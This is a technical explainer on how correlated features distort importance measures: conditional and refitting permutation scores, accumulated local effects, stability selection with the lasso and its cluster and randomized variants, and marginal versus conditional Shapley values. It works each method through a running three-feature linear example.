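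P-values for the conditional score can be wrong because, for an irrelevant feature, the score's variation shrinks toward zero faster than the usual normal approximation allows. Reyero Lobo and colleagues therefore say that the test by Chamma and colleagues needs a correction. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026), which proposes a new test with finite-sample guarantees, also says that standard t-tests are invalid for both conditional and refitting scores.

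Reyero Lobo and colleagues offer two solutions: a wider margin of error, and a Wilcoxon test, which uses ranks to compare each case's error before and after the shuffle. The test's false-positive rate can exceed the chosen level by at most the distance between the estimated and the true conditional distribution. They tried both on breast cancer data with an artificial irrelevant feature added. The wider margin was so conservative that they found no important features with it. With the Wilcoxon test they found some and still kept false positives under control.

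### Two strong duplicates can both look unimportant

The scores for model A so far, together with scores for X1 and X2 as a pair, are:

| Method | X1 | X2 | X3 | X1 and X2 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain shuffling | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7.6 |
| Conditional shuffling | 0.38 | 0.38 | 2 | 7.6 |
| Refitting | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1 | 3.8 |

The conditional and refitting scores of X3 are more than five times those of X1 or X2, but discarding both X1 and X2 would be a serious mistake. A model with X3 alone has an error of 4.8, compared with 1 for model A. The low score of X1 is correct only while X2 stays in the model. Removing X1 raises the error by 0.19, but X2 then has no substitute, and its refitting score rises from 0.19 to 3.61. An analyst who removes features by conditional or refitting scores should therefore remove one at a time and recompute the remaining scores after each removal.

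Chamma and colleagues acknowledge that two highly correlated features both get a conditional importance of zero, and they attribute this to the definition of conditional importance, not to their estimation method. Molnar and colleagues warn that readers may wrongly conclude that such features are irrelevant to the model.

Shuffling the duplicates together recovers their joint importance. The analyst applies the same reordering to both columns, so each row receives X1 and X2 from the same other row. A row with X1 at 2 and X2 at −2 therefore remains as rare as before. Model A uses the two features only through their sum, X1 + X2, whose variance is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8. Shuffling them together raises the error by twice that, 7.6, while retraining without both features raises it by 3.8.

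The group score is larger than 4, the sum of the two plain scores, because replacing X1 and X2 with values from the same other row usually causes errors in the same direction. With a correlation of −0.9, the errors would usually be in opposite directions. The variance of X1 + X2 would be 0.2 and the pair would score 0.4, although each feature alone would still have a plain score of 2. The two terms would nearly cancel in realistic rows, so the pair would hardly affect the predictions.

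Grouping requires the analyst to choose the groups, by subject matter or by the strength of the correlations, and a group score gives no information about the individual members. If the group is correlated with features outside it, shuffling it jointly again creates unrealistic rows, so the analyst has to shuffle it conditionally on the rest. Still, the practical question is often about a group. Chamma and colleagues describe an earlier UK Biobank analysis that removed whole blocks of features. It suggested that brain measurements mattered less than social and demographic characteristics for predicting cognition and mood, which helps someone deciding whether brain scans are worth their price.

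An analyst can also choose which features to hold fixed. Burk and colleagues' software computes the resulting score, called *relative feature importance*. Holding nothing fixed gives plain importance, and holding all other features fixed gives conditional importance. The drug company could score each new test with only the established test held fixed. In model A, X1 scores 2 with X3 held fixed and 0.38 with X2 held fixed.

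### Checking whether plain shuffling is good enough

Conditional scores for forests are slow to compute in large samples, so it would help to know when plain scores are good enough. Foote and Krizanc designed the extrapolation test TRIP for this purpose. To get a p-value, the test takes each case's leaf distances for the feature and for the random baseline column, and swaps the two at random many times to estimate how large a difference could arise by chance. A low p-value suggests that shuffling the feature forces the forest to extrapolate.

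The test can detect the problem even when features have no linear correlation. It did so in one simulation where the first two features were the sine and cosine of a random angle, which have zero correlation although each nearly determines the other. With a weak correlation of 0.25, the result was unclear. The middle half of the p-values ran from roughly 0.3 to 0.7, and the plain scores were only slightly inflated. Foote and Krizanc therefore advise against a fixed cutoff of 0.05, since even mild inflation can change the order of features with similar scores.

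Foote and Krizanc also trained a forest to tell apart three varieties of wine from 13 properties of 178 wines. Proline, flavonoids, color intensity and alcohol had much lower p-values than ash or malic acid. The plain scores of those four properties exceeded their conditional scores by the most. Distances become uninformative when there are many features, as in gene data, so Foote and Krizanc suggest combining correlated features into a few summary features, each made from a small number of the originals, and testing those.

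TRIP applies only to tree-based models. A low p-value also doesn't show how wrong a score is, or in which direction, because dilution may affect the score too.

### Small steps instead of shuffles

Not everyone considers conditional scores an improvement. In *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (December 2025), Zhu and Apley call the understatement of correlated features just as concerning as extrapolation. If X3 had a coefficient of 0.5 in model A, its conditional score would be 0.5, above X1's 0.38, even though X1's coefficient is twice as large. Zhu and Apley care about the coefficient because the correlation may not last, for instance if someone later controls X1 and X2 separately.

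Zhu and Apley propose a score that needs neither large shuffles nor a model of the features. It builds on *accumulated local effects*, a method for plotting how a prediction depends on one feature:

1. Sort the cases by the feature and divide them into intervals with equal numbers of cases.
2. For each case, compute the prediction with the feature at the upper and at the lower end of its interval, and leave the other features alone. The difference is a local effect.
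3. Average the local effects in each interval and add up the averages from left to right, which gives a curve.
4. Take the variance of the curve over the data as the importance of the feature.

Each case moves only a short distance, so it stays close to realistic values. Averaging hides interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. To include interactions in a total score, Zhu and Apley join individual local effects from neighboring intervals into many separate curves and measure the variance across all of them. In model A, the local effect of X1 is the width of the interval, so the curve is a straight line with slope 1. X1, X2 and X3 all score 1. Plain shuffling gives the same ranking but creates impossible rows.

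To test how stable the scores are, they trained 100 neural networks, each on a new sample of 200 cases with two almost identical features of about equal importance. On a square-root scale, the second feature's plain permutation score averaged 0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.19, while its new score averaged 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.03. In the most extreme network, plain shuffling gave the two features scores of 0.20 and 0.93.

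In another simulation, Zhu and Apley generated 10,000 cases with four features, two of which, x2 and x3, had a correlation of 0.9. They made x1 and x2 equally important and x3 less so. They then trained a neural network, a random forest and boosted trees, which are trained one after another to correct earlier errors. All three models predicted about equally well. The new score gave nearly the right pattern of importance for all three. Plain shuffling did so for the network, but it ranked x3 above x2 for the forest. The new score took 2 to 3 seconds per feature, compared with 10 seconds to a minute for 50 plain shuffles.

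Borgonovo and colleagues had less success with two other scores based on accumulated local effects. One gave values far from the correct ones and, they report, still suffered from extrapolation. Both scores depended on the number of intervals. Their formulas differ from that of Zhu and Apley's newer score, so these results don't refute it, but they are a reason to recompute any such score with several interval sizes.

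Zhu and Apley claim to avoid two problems, extrapolation and the understatement of conditional scores. Dilution remains, because for a linear model the new score is half the plain one. The score also can't be used to decide which features to collect. X1 scores 1 in model A whatever its correlation with X2, but its refitting score is only 0.19, so a new model would lose little accuracy without it.

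## What does stability selection say about correlated features?

Stability selection takes a data set and a *selection procedure*, which is any method that turns data into a list of chosen features. It doesn't explain a fitted model. For example, shuffling X2 raises the squared error of model A, f = x1 + x2 + x3, by 2 but doesn't change the error of the slightly less accurate model f = 2·x1 + x3. Stability selection gives the same result for both models because it doesn't use either formula.

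Stability selection can still help explain a fitted model, mainly by showing whether the model's choice among correlated features was due to chance in the sample. But correlation also distorts how often stability selection picks each feature.

### The lasso

The most common selection procedure is the *lasso*, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996. It fits a linear model by minimizing

½ × average squared error + λ × (|b1| + |b2| + … + |bp|),

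where the b's are the coefficients and the analyst has put all features on the same scale. The second term charges a price of λ for every unit of coefficient. A coefficient moves away from zero only if the feature's covariance with the part of the outcome that the model leaves unexplained exceeds λ. Many coefficients therefore stay at exactly zero, and the lasso selects the features whose coefficients don't. If λ is very large it selects nothing, and as λ falls, features enter the model one after another.

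In the running example, X1 and X2 each have a covariance of 1.9 with Y, 1 from its own term and 0.9 through the other. X3 has a covariance of 1 with Y. In a very large sample, the lasso selects nothing if λ is above 1.9, X1 and X2 if λ is between 1 and 1.9, and all three features if λ is below 1. The penalty also shrinks the coefficients. At λ = 0.5 they are about 0.74, 0.74 and 0.5, although the true ones are all 1.

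### Counting selections over half-samples

In real data the list of selected features depends on λ, which is hard to choose, and on which cases happen to be in the sample. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, proposed a way to reduce both problems:

1. Choose a selection procedure, such as the lasso with one value of λ or a range of values.
2. Draw half of the cases at random, run the procedure on them and record which features it picks.
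3. Repeat this about 100 times with new halves.
4. For each feature, compute the *selection proportion*, the share of half-samples in which the procedure picked it. With a range of λ values, use the highest proportion that the feature reaches at any of them.
5. Keep the features whose proportion reaches a threshold π.

In Meinshausen and Bühlmann's experience, any selection-frequency threshold between 0.6 and 0.9 gives similar results, and the choice of λ matters much less than it does for a single lasso fit. When there are more features than cases, stability selection takes roughly three times as long as ten-fold cross-validation, the usual way to choose λ by testing predictions on held-out cases.

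Meinshausen and Bühlmann illustrated the method with data on the activity of 4,088 genes in 115 samples of a bacterium that produces riboflavin (vitamin B2). They drew six genes at random from the 200 most strongly associated with riboflavin production and shuffled the other 4,082 across the samples, so a good method should select all six and no others. In the ordinary lasso, three of the six stood out from the shuffled genes, but the other three did not. With λ chosen by cross-validation, the lasso included 14 shuffled genes. The first four genes that stability selection selected were all unshuffled.

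This fairly tests how the method handles thousands of useless features, but it is an easy test for correlated ones. The researchers applied the same reordering to all 4,082 genes, which preserved their correlations with each other but removed their correlations with the other six, so no useless gene resembled a useful one.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann also ran simulations in 64 settings, including several kinds of correlated features. Stability selection did about as well as the procedure it was built on when the features were independent, and found at least as many relevant features without error when they were correlated.

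### The bound on false selections

A false selection is a feature that reaches the threshold although its coefficient in the true linear model is zero. Let p be the number of features and q the average number that the procedure picks from a half-sample. For a threshold π above one half, Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that

expected number of false selections ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) × p).

With 1,000 features and a threshold of 0.9, if the analyst sets λ so that the lasso picks about 28 features per half-sample, the expected number of false selections is at most 28² / (0.8 × 1,000) = 0.98.

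The reasoning is easiest to follow when the half-samples come in pairs that share no cases. *Variable selection with error control* (Shah and Samworth, 2011) introduced this variant as *complementary pairs*. Suppose the lasso picks 28 of 1,000 features, and picks irrelevant ones no more often than average. An irrelevant feature then has at most a 2.8% chance of being picked in one half. The two halves are independent, so its chance of being picked in both is at most 0.08%. To be picked in 90% of the halves, it can be missing from at most a tenth of them, which affects at most a fifth of the pairs. The lasso must therefore pick it in both halves of at least 80% of the pairs. A share that averages at most 0.08% can reach 80% at most about once in 1,000 times, so with 1,000 features there is at most about one false selection on average.

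The original proof assumes that the procedure does no worse than random guessing, which is rarely a problem. It also assumes that the irrelevant features are *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping their labels wouldn't change how likely the procedure is to pick them. Correlation easily breaks the second assumption. An irrelevant feature that is correlated with a relevant one is much more likely to be picked than one that is correlated with nothing, so the figure of 2.8% doesn't apply to it.

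Meinshausen and Bühlmann checked whether the bound holds in practice. They took real features from the riboflavin data and a study of DNA sequences, and simulated the outcome from a few of them, chosen at random. Unlike in the shuffling experiment, the irrelevant features kept their correlations with the relevant ones. Across 72 settings, the number of false selections stayed close to the target of at most 2.5, and stability selection found nearly as many relevant features as the cross-validated lasso.

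Shah and Samworth removed both assumptions, and their bound holds even for a single pair of halves. In their example, the base procedure picks 50 of 1,000 features and the threshold is 0.6. Some features have a below-average chance of selection, and complementary pairs keep, on average, at most 25% as many of these as the base procedure picks. With 50 pairs, this bound falls to about 13% if the share of pairs in which the procedure picks such a feature in both halves has a distribution with a single peak.

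The new bound limits how many features with a *low selection probability* get through, whereas an analyst usually wants to know how many *irrelevant* features do. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014), which combines stability selection with boosting instead of the lasso, describes this as the drawback of dropping the assumptions. Shah and Samworth defend the change by arguing that stability selection can only be as good as its base procedure, so the most one can hope for is that it keeps the features the procedure tends to pick and discards those it tends to ignore. If the lasso selects an irrelevant feature in half of the half-samples, their bound still holds but doesn't cover that feature.

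### Vote splitting

Correlation can also make stability selection miss relevant features. If two features are nearly identical, the lasso may pick one in some half-samples and the other in the rest, so that neither reaches the threshold. Shah and Samworth described such variables as splitting the vote, and Faletto and Bien (2022) proved in *Cluster Stability Selection* that this happens.

In their theorem, the outcome depends on a hidden variable and, slightly less strongly, on a lone measured feature. The analyst also has two slightly noisy copies of the hidden variable. The selection procedure takes the first two features that enter the lasso. As the sample grows, these are almost always one of the copies, with equal chances for each, and then the lone feature. The selection proportions tend to 1/2 for each copy and 1 for the lone feature. A threshold of 0.6 would discard both copies, although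 either of them alone predicts the outcome better than the lone feature does.

The theorem applies only when the copies become more alike as the sample grows and the hidden variable's coefficient lies in a small interval just above that of the lone feature. If the hidden signal is much stronger, the lasso may select both copies before the lone feature.

The running example shows why. Let the lasso pick two features from a very large half-sample. X1 and X2 both enter before X3, as calculated above, so the vote doesn't split at all. Now replace the lasso with *forward selection*, which starts with the best single feature and then adds whichever one reduces the error most. It begins with X1 or X2, with equal chances, and the squared error is then 2.19. Adding the other member of the pair would reduce it only to 2, and adding X3 reduces it to 1.19, so X3 always comes second. The selection proportions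 are:

| Procedure, limited to two features | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Forward selection | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Forward selection gives X1 its full coefficient of 1.9 at once, which leaves little for X2 to explain. The lasso raises the coefficient of X1 gradually, and X2 enters almost immediately because most of the shared signal is still unexplained. The two methods differ less when the features are more alike. With 200 cases and a correlation of 0.99, small chance differences between X1 and X2 would lead the lasso to take X3 second more often than not. The proportions in the table come from the same data and true formula, so they don't measure how important X3 is.

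Faletto and Bien also tested a less delicate example. They simulated 200 observations of 100 features: ten proxies for a hidden variable with a coefficient of 1.5, ten weak signals with coefficients from 1 down to about 0.3, and 80 noise features. Each proxy had a correlation of 0.9 with the hidden variable. They ranked the features by selection proportion, trained linear models on the top features, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times. The proxies were the most useful single features, but they ranked below many of the weak signals. At most model sizes, the models predicted worse than those built from the order in which features entered a single lasso fit.

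At most model sizes, stability selection also returned nearly the same features from one simulated data set to the next, more consistently than any other method. It did so because it regularly left out the proxies. The other methods looked less stable because they picked a proxy early on, a different one each time. A list of features can therefore be reproducible because it omits the most useful information.

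### Counting groups instead of single features

The obvious remedy is to count the copies together. *Cluster stability selection*, Faletto and Bien's proposal, requires the analyst to divide the features into clusters of near-duplicates first. The score of a cluster C is

Θ(C) = share of half-samples in which the procedure picks at least one feature from C.

Under forward selection in the running example, the cluster {X1, X2} scores 1, the same as X3. For the regression that follows, the analyst replaces the cluster with a weighted average of its members. The weights can be equal or proportional to the members' selection proportions, or all the weight can go to the member selected most often. If the members are noisy proxies of differing quality, the ideal weight for each is inversely proportional to its noise variance. In a simulation with five good proxies and ten poor ones, weighting by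 selection proportion came closest to these ideal weights.

Shah and Samworth's bound also holds with clusters in place of features, whatever the clusters are, but it works well only if the clusters are sensible. Suppose one cluster contains 50 unrelated, irrelevant features. If the lasso picks each of them in 2.8% of the half-samples, more or less independently, it picks at least one in about 76%, which is enough for the cluster to pass a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7.

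Faletto and Bien also applied the method to 1,058 lines of the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*, to predict flowering time from 1,000 genetic markers. Neighboring markers are often correlated, so they grouped the markers automatically by correlation. Across 100 random splits of the data, cluster stability selection with weights proportional to the selection proportions gave the best predictions.

A feature can depend on several others without belonging to a cluster of highly correlated features. For example, a borrower's total debt is the sum of a mortgage, a car loan and a card balance. It may be only moderately correlated with each of them, although together they determine it completely. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (Zhang, Bien and Taeb, 2025) handles such cases by giving each feature partial credit for being selected, equal to the share of its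 variance that a linear combination of the selected features explains. The feature's stability is the average of this share over the half-samples.

Forward selection picks X1 and X3 in half of the half-samples, and X2 and X3 in the other half. X1 explains all of its own variance and 0.9² = 81% of the variance of X2, and vice versa. X1 and X2 therefore each get a stability of (1 + 0.81)/2 = 0.905, compared with a plain selection proportion of 0.5, and X3 gets a stability of 1.

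Taking all three features would be redundant, so Zhang and colleagues also define the stability of a set as the lowest stability of any linear combination of its members. In the set {X1, X2}, the least stable combination is the difference X1 − X2. Neither feature alone accounts for more than 5% of its variance, so the set has a stability of 0.05. The sets {X1, X3} and {X2, X3} each have a stability of 0.905, so with a threshold of 0.8 the method returns both as alternative models. This is more informative than a single list because it shows which features can replace which.

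In one simulation with a threshold of 0.8, plain stability selection kept no features and had a test error of 17.38. Cluster stability selection kept eight features, with an error of 9.20, and the subspace method kept 12, with an error of 0.32. That example favors the new method. In a second simulation, some features were close to the sum of two, three or four others, and the researchers tuned each method for its lowest test error. When the base procedure was a regression with a limit on the number of features, the errors were 0.34 for plain stability selection, 0.26 for the cluster version and 0.19 for the subspace version. The regression without a stability method also reached 0.19, but with more false selections. With the lasso as the base procedure, all three stability methods had an error of 0.19. The base procedure heavily affects how much the vote splits and how much reducing the splitting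 helps.

Zhang and colleagues also analyzed the activity of 1,111 gene probes in 189 breast cancer tumors. Plain stability selection seldom selected anything. Their method returned many stable sets, some of which differed only in whether they contained the gene EIF4G1 or the gene TOP1. These two genes have a correlation of 0.926. The method assumes that prediction depends on linear combinations of features. Its guarantee that the returned sets contain exactly one feature from each relevant cluster also requires the base procedure to pick at least one such feature in every half-sample. If there are many features, the algorithm can't list every stable set, so it returns a random selection.

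### Irrelevant features that look relevant

Pooling the counts doesn't help if the lasso tends to select the wrong feature. Meinshausen and Bühlmann give a simple example. Two independent features each affect the outcome with a coefficient of 1. A third has no effect but has a correlation of ρ with each of them, so its covariance with the outcome is 2ρ. If ρ is above 0.5, this is larger than the covariance of either real cause, and the lasso selects the irrelevant feature first however much data there is. For the lasso to find exactly the right features, the irrelevant ones must not be too closely aligned with the relevant ones. This requirement is called the *irrepresentable condition*, and in this example it is 2ρ < 1.

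Drawing half-samples can't solve this, because the correlation is about the same in every half. In *2D Stability Selection*, Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2026) simulated 100 cases and 1,000 features. Five features were relevant, and another ten were irrelevant but correlated with them strongly enough to violate the condition. Stability selection picked those ten correlated features in 47% of the half-samples on average and the four weaker relevant features in 56%, so no threshold reliably separates the two groups.

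Meinshausen and Bühlmann's own remedy is the *randomized lasso*, which multiplies each feature's penalty by a random factor between 1 and 1/α in every run, where α is usually between 0.2 and 0.8. In some runs the irrelevant feature has a much higher penalty than the two real causes. The real causes then enter first and together explain the outcome, so the irrelevant feature adds nothing. A single run with random penalties would be useless, but over many runs the irrelevant feature's selection proportion falls, while those of the real causes stay close to 1. In the riboflavin experiment with α = 0.2, all six unshuffled genes emerged before any shuffled one.

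The guarantee for the randomized lasso replaces the irrepresentable condition with the weaker requirement that no small group of features is close to linearly dependent, which still rules out near-duplicates. The randomized lasso also can't fix vote splitting, because with two copies of the same feature, the random penalties only determine which one enters the model.

Nouraie and colleagues add increasing amounts of random noise to the features and keep those that the lasso still selects. Noise with a standard deviation half that of the features reduced the impostors' selection proportion from 47% to 9%. The weak relevant features kept proportions of 54% to 62% with noise of up to 0.4 standard deviations, but too much noise removes them too.

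On average, the added noise acts like an extra penalty on the squared coefficients. The researchers found that adding this penalty directly, without noise, excluded the impostors just as well, but they warn that it can make the selection worse. It cannot help in Meinshausen and Bühlmann's example with two equal causes, because it shrinks the coefficients of the real causes and so leaves more of the outcome for the irrelevant feature to explain.

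### Ranking the features first

Two other methods choose between correlated features before half-sampling starts. Both first rank all features with a screening method that accounts for their correlations when estimating how well each one predicts the outcome.

*Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (Nouraie, Smith and Muller, 2025) goes through the features in ranked order and replaces each one with the part that the earlier ones can't predict, rescaled to a common size. It then runs the lasso on the resulting uncorrelated columns. If X1 ranks first in the running example, it stays as it is and X2 becomes the remainder X2 − 0.9·X1. After rescaling, the remainder's covariance with Y is 0.44, compared with 1.9 for X1 and 1 for X3, so a lasso limited to two features picks X1 and X3 in every large half-sample.

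Decorrelation works only if each relevant feature ranks above the irrelevant features correlated with it. To show this, the researchers simulated 50 cases and 500 features in five correlated groups, each with one relevant feature in the last position. They decorrelated the features in their original order instead of ranking them first. The selections were more stable than without decorrelation, but their accuracy was zero at every threshold.

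On a version of the riboflavin data with 71 samples, the method selected the gene YXLD in 94.5% of the half-samples and LYSC in 80.5%. *On the Selection Stability of Stability Selection and Its Applications* (2024) tunes λ using an index of how similar the selected sets are across half-samples, where 1 means identical sets. The index rose from about 0.2 to 0.75.

*A Stable Lasso* (Nouraie, Zhu and Muller, November 2025) leaves the features unchanged and multiplies each feature's penalty, λ, by 1 − 1/rank. The top-ranked feature therefore has no penalty, the second has a penalty of 0.5λ, and the tenth has 0.9λ. An advantage is that the method selects the original features rather than what decorrelation leaves of them.

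The researchers compared the Stable Lasso with other methods on 100 simulated data sets, each with 100 cases and 1,000 features in five groups. Correlations within the groups ranged from 0.8 to 0.99. The Stable Lasso was more accurate than the plain lasso at every threshold and had a median stability of 0.75. Decorrelation was slightly more stable and slightly less accurate than the Stable Lasso. The most stable method, a version of the lasso that takes its penalties from a first lasso fit, had very poor accuracy.

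The Stable Lasso also beat a modified version of the randomized lasso. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed drawing new random penalties for every half-sample, but this performed so badly that the researchers drew the penalties once and reused them. This is not surprising, since each relevant feature had 199 close correlates, far from the conditions of Meinshausen and Bühlmann's theorem.

Both ranking methods compute the ranking from all the cases, including the outcome, and then hold it fixed while they draw the half-samples, so the half-samples don't test the ranking. In the running example, chance decides whether X1 or X2 ranks first. With X1 first, decorrelation gives proportions of 1, 0 and 1, and with X2 first it gives 0, 1 and 1. Either way, an analyst would conclude from the proportions that the choice between X1 and X2 was certain. *A Stable Lasso* itself points out that any fixed,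 unequal set of penalties tends to make selection more stable, even one that favors irrelevant features. To measure the uncertainty in the choice, the analyst would have to repeat the ranking in each half-sample.

### What the proportions add to an explanation

Suppose the bank's fitted model relies heavily on monthly salary and hardly at all on yearly income, and permutation importance correctly shows this. Stability selection on the same loans might pick salary in half of the half-samples and yearly income in the other half, so that it always picks one of them. Information about income is then a dependable predictor of default in these data, while the model's preference for salary is probably due to chance in the sample. If the procedure picked neither feature in most half-samples, the bank would have reason to doubt that income matters much. Meinshausen and Bühlmann note that an analyst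 can count how often the procedure picks at least one feature from a set, or all of them. For correlated features, these joint counts are more useful than the individual proportions.

This inference depends on how closely the selection procedure matches the model's training procedure. The lasso fits linear effects. Suppose very small and very large loans default often, and medium-sized loans rarely do. A random forest can use loan size, but the lasso may hardly ever select it, and a low selection proportion would be no reason to distrust the forest.

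Stability selection can use any procedure that maps data to a set of features, not only the lasso, as Faletto and Bien emphasize. An analyst could train a forest on each half-sample and pick the ten features with the highest importance. But faults in the importance score then affect the selection counts. If plain shuffling inflates the scores of correlated features in every half-sample, stability selection will reliably pick those features.

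Nouraie and colleagues mention recent work on this problem in *2D Stability Selection*. Melikechi and Miller (2026) developed a version that integrates the selection proportions over the range of λ and has much tighter bounds on false selections. Li and Melikechi (2026) combined it with ensembles of decision trees. Retraining the bank's own model on new samples would test its explanation more directly but would take more computation.

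Shah and Samworth point out that the selection proportion estimates a feature's chance of being selected from half the cases, which can differ from its chance with all of them. Because a half-sample contains less information, a weak but real effect may look less dependable than it would with the full sample.

Stability selection affects an explanation most when the analyst uses it to choose the features before training. If the selections were split roughly evenly between salary and yearly income, a threshold of 0.6 would remove both from the table. The bank would then train a model with no direct information about income, and the importance scores for that model would omit income too, even if they described the model accurately.

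## How do ordinary Shapley values split credit between correlated features?

Unlike stability selection, Shapley values explain a fitted model, one prediction at a time. For the case x = (1, 0.5, 1), model A predicts 2.5, and its average prediction is 0. Filling in unknown features by marginal replacement gives the three features credits of 1, 0.5 and 1, while conditional replacement gives them 1.225, 0.275 and 1. Both sets add up to 2.5, and researchers have argued since 2019 about which kind of replacement to use.

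### The definition

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the winnings of a game among players who had earned them together. According to *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for conditional Shapley values, Štrumbelj and Kononenko first applied the rule to predictions in 2010. The features are the players and the prediction is the winnings. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee popularized this use in 2017 with SHAP, a method and software package.

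The rule needs a *value function* v(S), the expected prediction when only the features in the set S are known. With no features known, v is the average prediction. With all of them known, it is the prediction itself. Now imagine revealing the features one at a time. Each feature's contribution is the change in v at the moment it appears, and its Shapley value is the average of its contributions over all possible orders. For feature j out of M features, this is

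φj = sum over all sets S without j of  |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × [v(S with j) − v(S)],

where |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction in front of the brackets is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before j. With three features there are six orders. The set before X1 is empty in two of them, {X2} in one, {X3} in one and {X2, X3} in two, so the weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3.

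Shapley values have four useful properties:

- *Efficiency*: the credits add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.
- *Symmetry*: two features get equal credit if adding either one to any set of other features changes v by the same amount.
- *Dummy*: a feature that never changes v gets zero.
- *Linearity*: if a model is the sum of two models, each feature's credit is the sum of its credits in the two.

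No other rule has all four. This theorem starts from a given v and doesn't help to choose one, though people often cite it as a reason to trust Shapley values. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) says that the many ways of defining v make the uniqueness result meaningless for explaining models.

### The running case, step by step

All three features have a mean of 0, so with marginal replacement v(S) is the sum of the known values. With conditional replacement, knowing that X1 is 1 raises the expected value of X2 to 0.9, and knowing that X2 is 0.5 raises the expected value of X1 to 0.45.

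| Known features | v, marginal | v, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| X1 | 1 | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 |
| X2 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95 |
| X3 | 1 | 1 |
| X1 and X2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| X1 and X3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| X2 and X3 | 1.5 | 1.95 |
| All three | 2.5 | 2.5 |

In the marginal column, revealing X1 raises v by 1 no matter which other features are already known, so its Shapley value is 1. Likewise, X2 gets 0.5 and X3 gets 1. For any linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average.

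In the conditional column, the contribution of X1 depends on whether X2 is already known. If X1 comes first, v rises by 1.9 (from 0 to 1.9, or from 1 to 2.9 if X3 is known). If X2 comes first, X1 adds only 0.55 (from 0.95 to 1.5, or from 1.95 to 2.5). Each happens in half of the orders:

X1: (1.9 + 0.55) / 2 = 1.225

X2: (0.95 − 0.4) / 2 = 0.275

X3: 1 in every order

The −0.4 is the contribution of X2 when X1 is already known. Given X1 = 1, the expected value of X2 is 0.9. Its actual value is 0.5, so the expected prediction falls from 1.9 to 1.5.

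X1 and X2 together get 1.5 under both definitions, which differ only in how they split that total between the two features. The totals match because the pair is independent of X3 and model A adds the pair's part to X3's part. When both conditions hold for a group of correlated features, an analyst can report the group's total without choosing between the definitions.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives a general formula for a linear model with two features that have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The conditional value of the first feature is

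φ1 = b1·x1 + (ρ/2) × (b2·x1 − b1·x2).

The first term is the marginal value, and the second is the credit that correlation moves between the features. If the two features are exact copies, conditional values give each half of their joint credit, whatever the coefficients. For the bank whose model uses monthly salary and ignores yearly income, marginal values give all the credit to salary, while conditional values divide it almost evenly.

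A conditional value of zero is also hard to interpret. Raskutti and colleagues point out that the dummy property gives zero to any feature that never changes v, but doesn't guarantee that every feature with a value of zero leaves v unchanged. If X2 were about 0.31 in the running case, it would raise v by 0.59 when it came before X1 and lower v by 0.59 when it came after, so its Shapley value would be zero.

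### Aas, Jullum and Løland's case for conditional values

Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as a conditional expectation, but their general-purpose algorithm, Kernel SHAP, computes it by marginal replacement. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) say the resulting explanations can be very wrong when features are correlated, because they depend partly on the model's output for combinations of values that rarely occur. Aas and colleagues also support the conditional definition because, of all estimates of the model's prediction based only on the features in S, the conditional expectation has the smallest average squared error.

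The conditional distribution is rarely known, and the analyst needs one for every set S, of which there are 1,024 with ten features. Aas and colleagues tried several ways to estimate these distributions. One assumes that the features are normally distributed. Another weights the training cases by how closely they resemble the explained case in the known features. They also combined the two, using weighted cases for up to three known features and the normal distribution for more, because close matches become rare when many features are known.

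Their simplest simulation closely resembles model A. The outcome was the sum of three normally distributed features plus a little noise, and every pair of features had the same correlation, which they varied from 0 to 0.98. They drew ten training sets of 2,000 cases, fitted a linear model to each and explained 100 new predictions per model. Kernel SHAP was accurate for independent features, but every proposed method beat it once the correlation exceeded 0.05. In a harder test with ten skewed features and a boosted-tree model, Kernel SHAP had an average error of 1.182 per Shapley value, compared with 0.199 for the best combined method. TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for tree models that should have handled dependence better, had an error of 1.181.

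These gaps are less telling than they seem, because "error" here means distance from the exact conditional Shapley value. In the linear simulation, the model extrapolates correctly to unrealistic rows, so the gap comes only from the difference between the marginal and conditional definitions. By the same measure, the marginal values for model A's case have an average error of 0.15, although they are correct as marginal values. The simulations show that marginal values approximate conditional ones poorly, but they don't show whether a user should want conditional values.

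The difference can also be large in practice. Aas and colleagues trained boosted trees on 12,696 bank customers to predict mortgage default from 28 summaries of their account activity. The two kinds of Shapley value differed greatly for the highest checking balance, which depends on many of the other features. They nearly agreed for the relative variability of transfers into the checking account, which is almost independent of the rest.

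### Credit for features that the model ignores

Conditional values can give credit to a feature the model ignores, a drawback that marginal values don't have. For the running case, the model f = 2·x1 + x3 has marginal Shapley values of 2, 0 and 1, but conditional values of 1.55, 0.45 and 1. X2 gets credit because learning that it is 0.5 raises the expected X1 to 0.45, and so raises the expected prediction by 0.9. This happens only in the half of the orders where X2 comes before X1, so X2 gets 0.45, which is more than the 0.275 it gets from model A. If the analyst drops X2 from the explanation, X1's credit rises from 1.55 to 2, although the model and its prediction haven't changed.

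This does not contradict the dummy property, which concerns the value function v. X2 changes v, even though it never changes the model f. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that users care about f. They trained a lasso model on data from 442 diabetes patients. It used three of the ten features, but the other seven also got nonzero conditional Shapley values. They worry that somebody auditing a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it uses a forbidden feature.

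They found a second problem, which arises when the analyst estimates the conditional distribution by averaging over the training cases that match exactly. If every value in the explained case is unique, as is common for continuous measurements, the only match is the case itself. Whichever feature comes first gets all the credit, so averaging over the orders gives every feature the same credit. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data was enough to cause this. Averaging over similar cases helps, but the results then depend on how similar the cases have to be.

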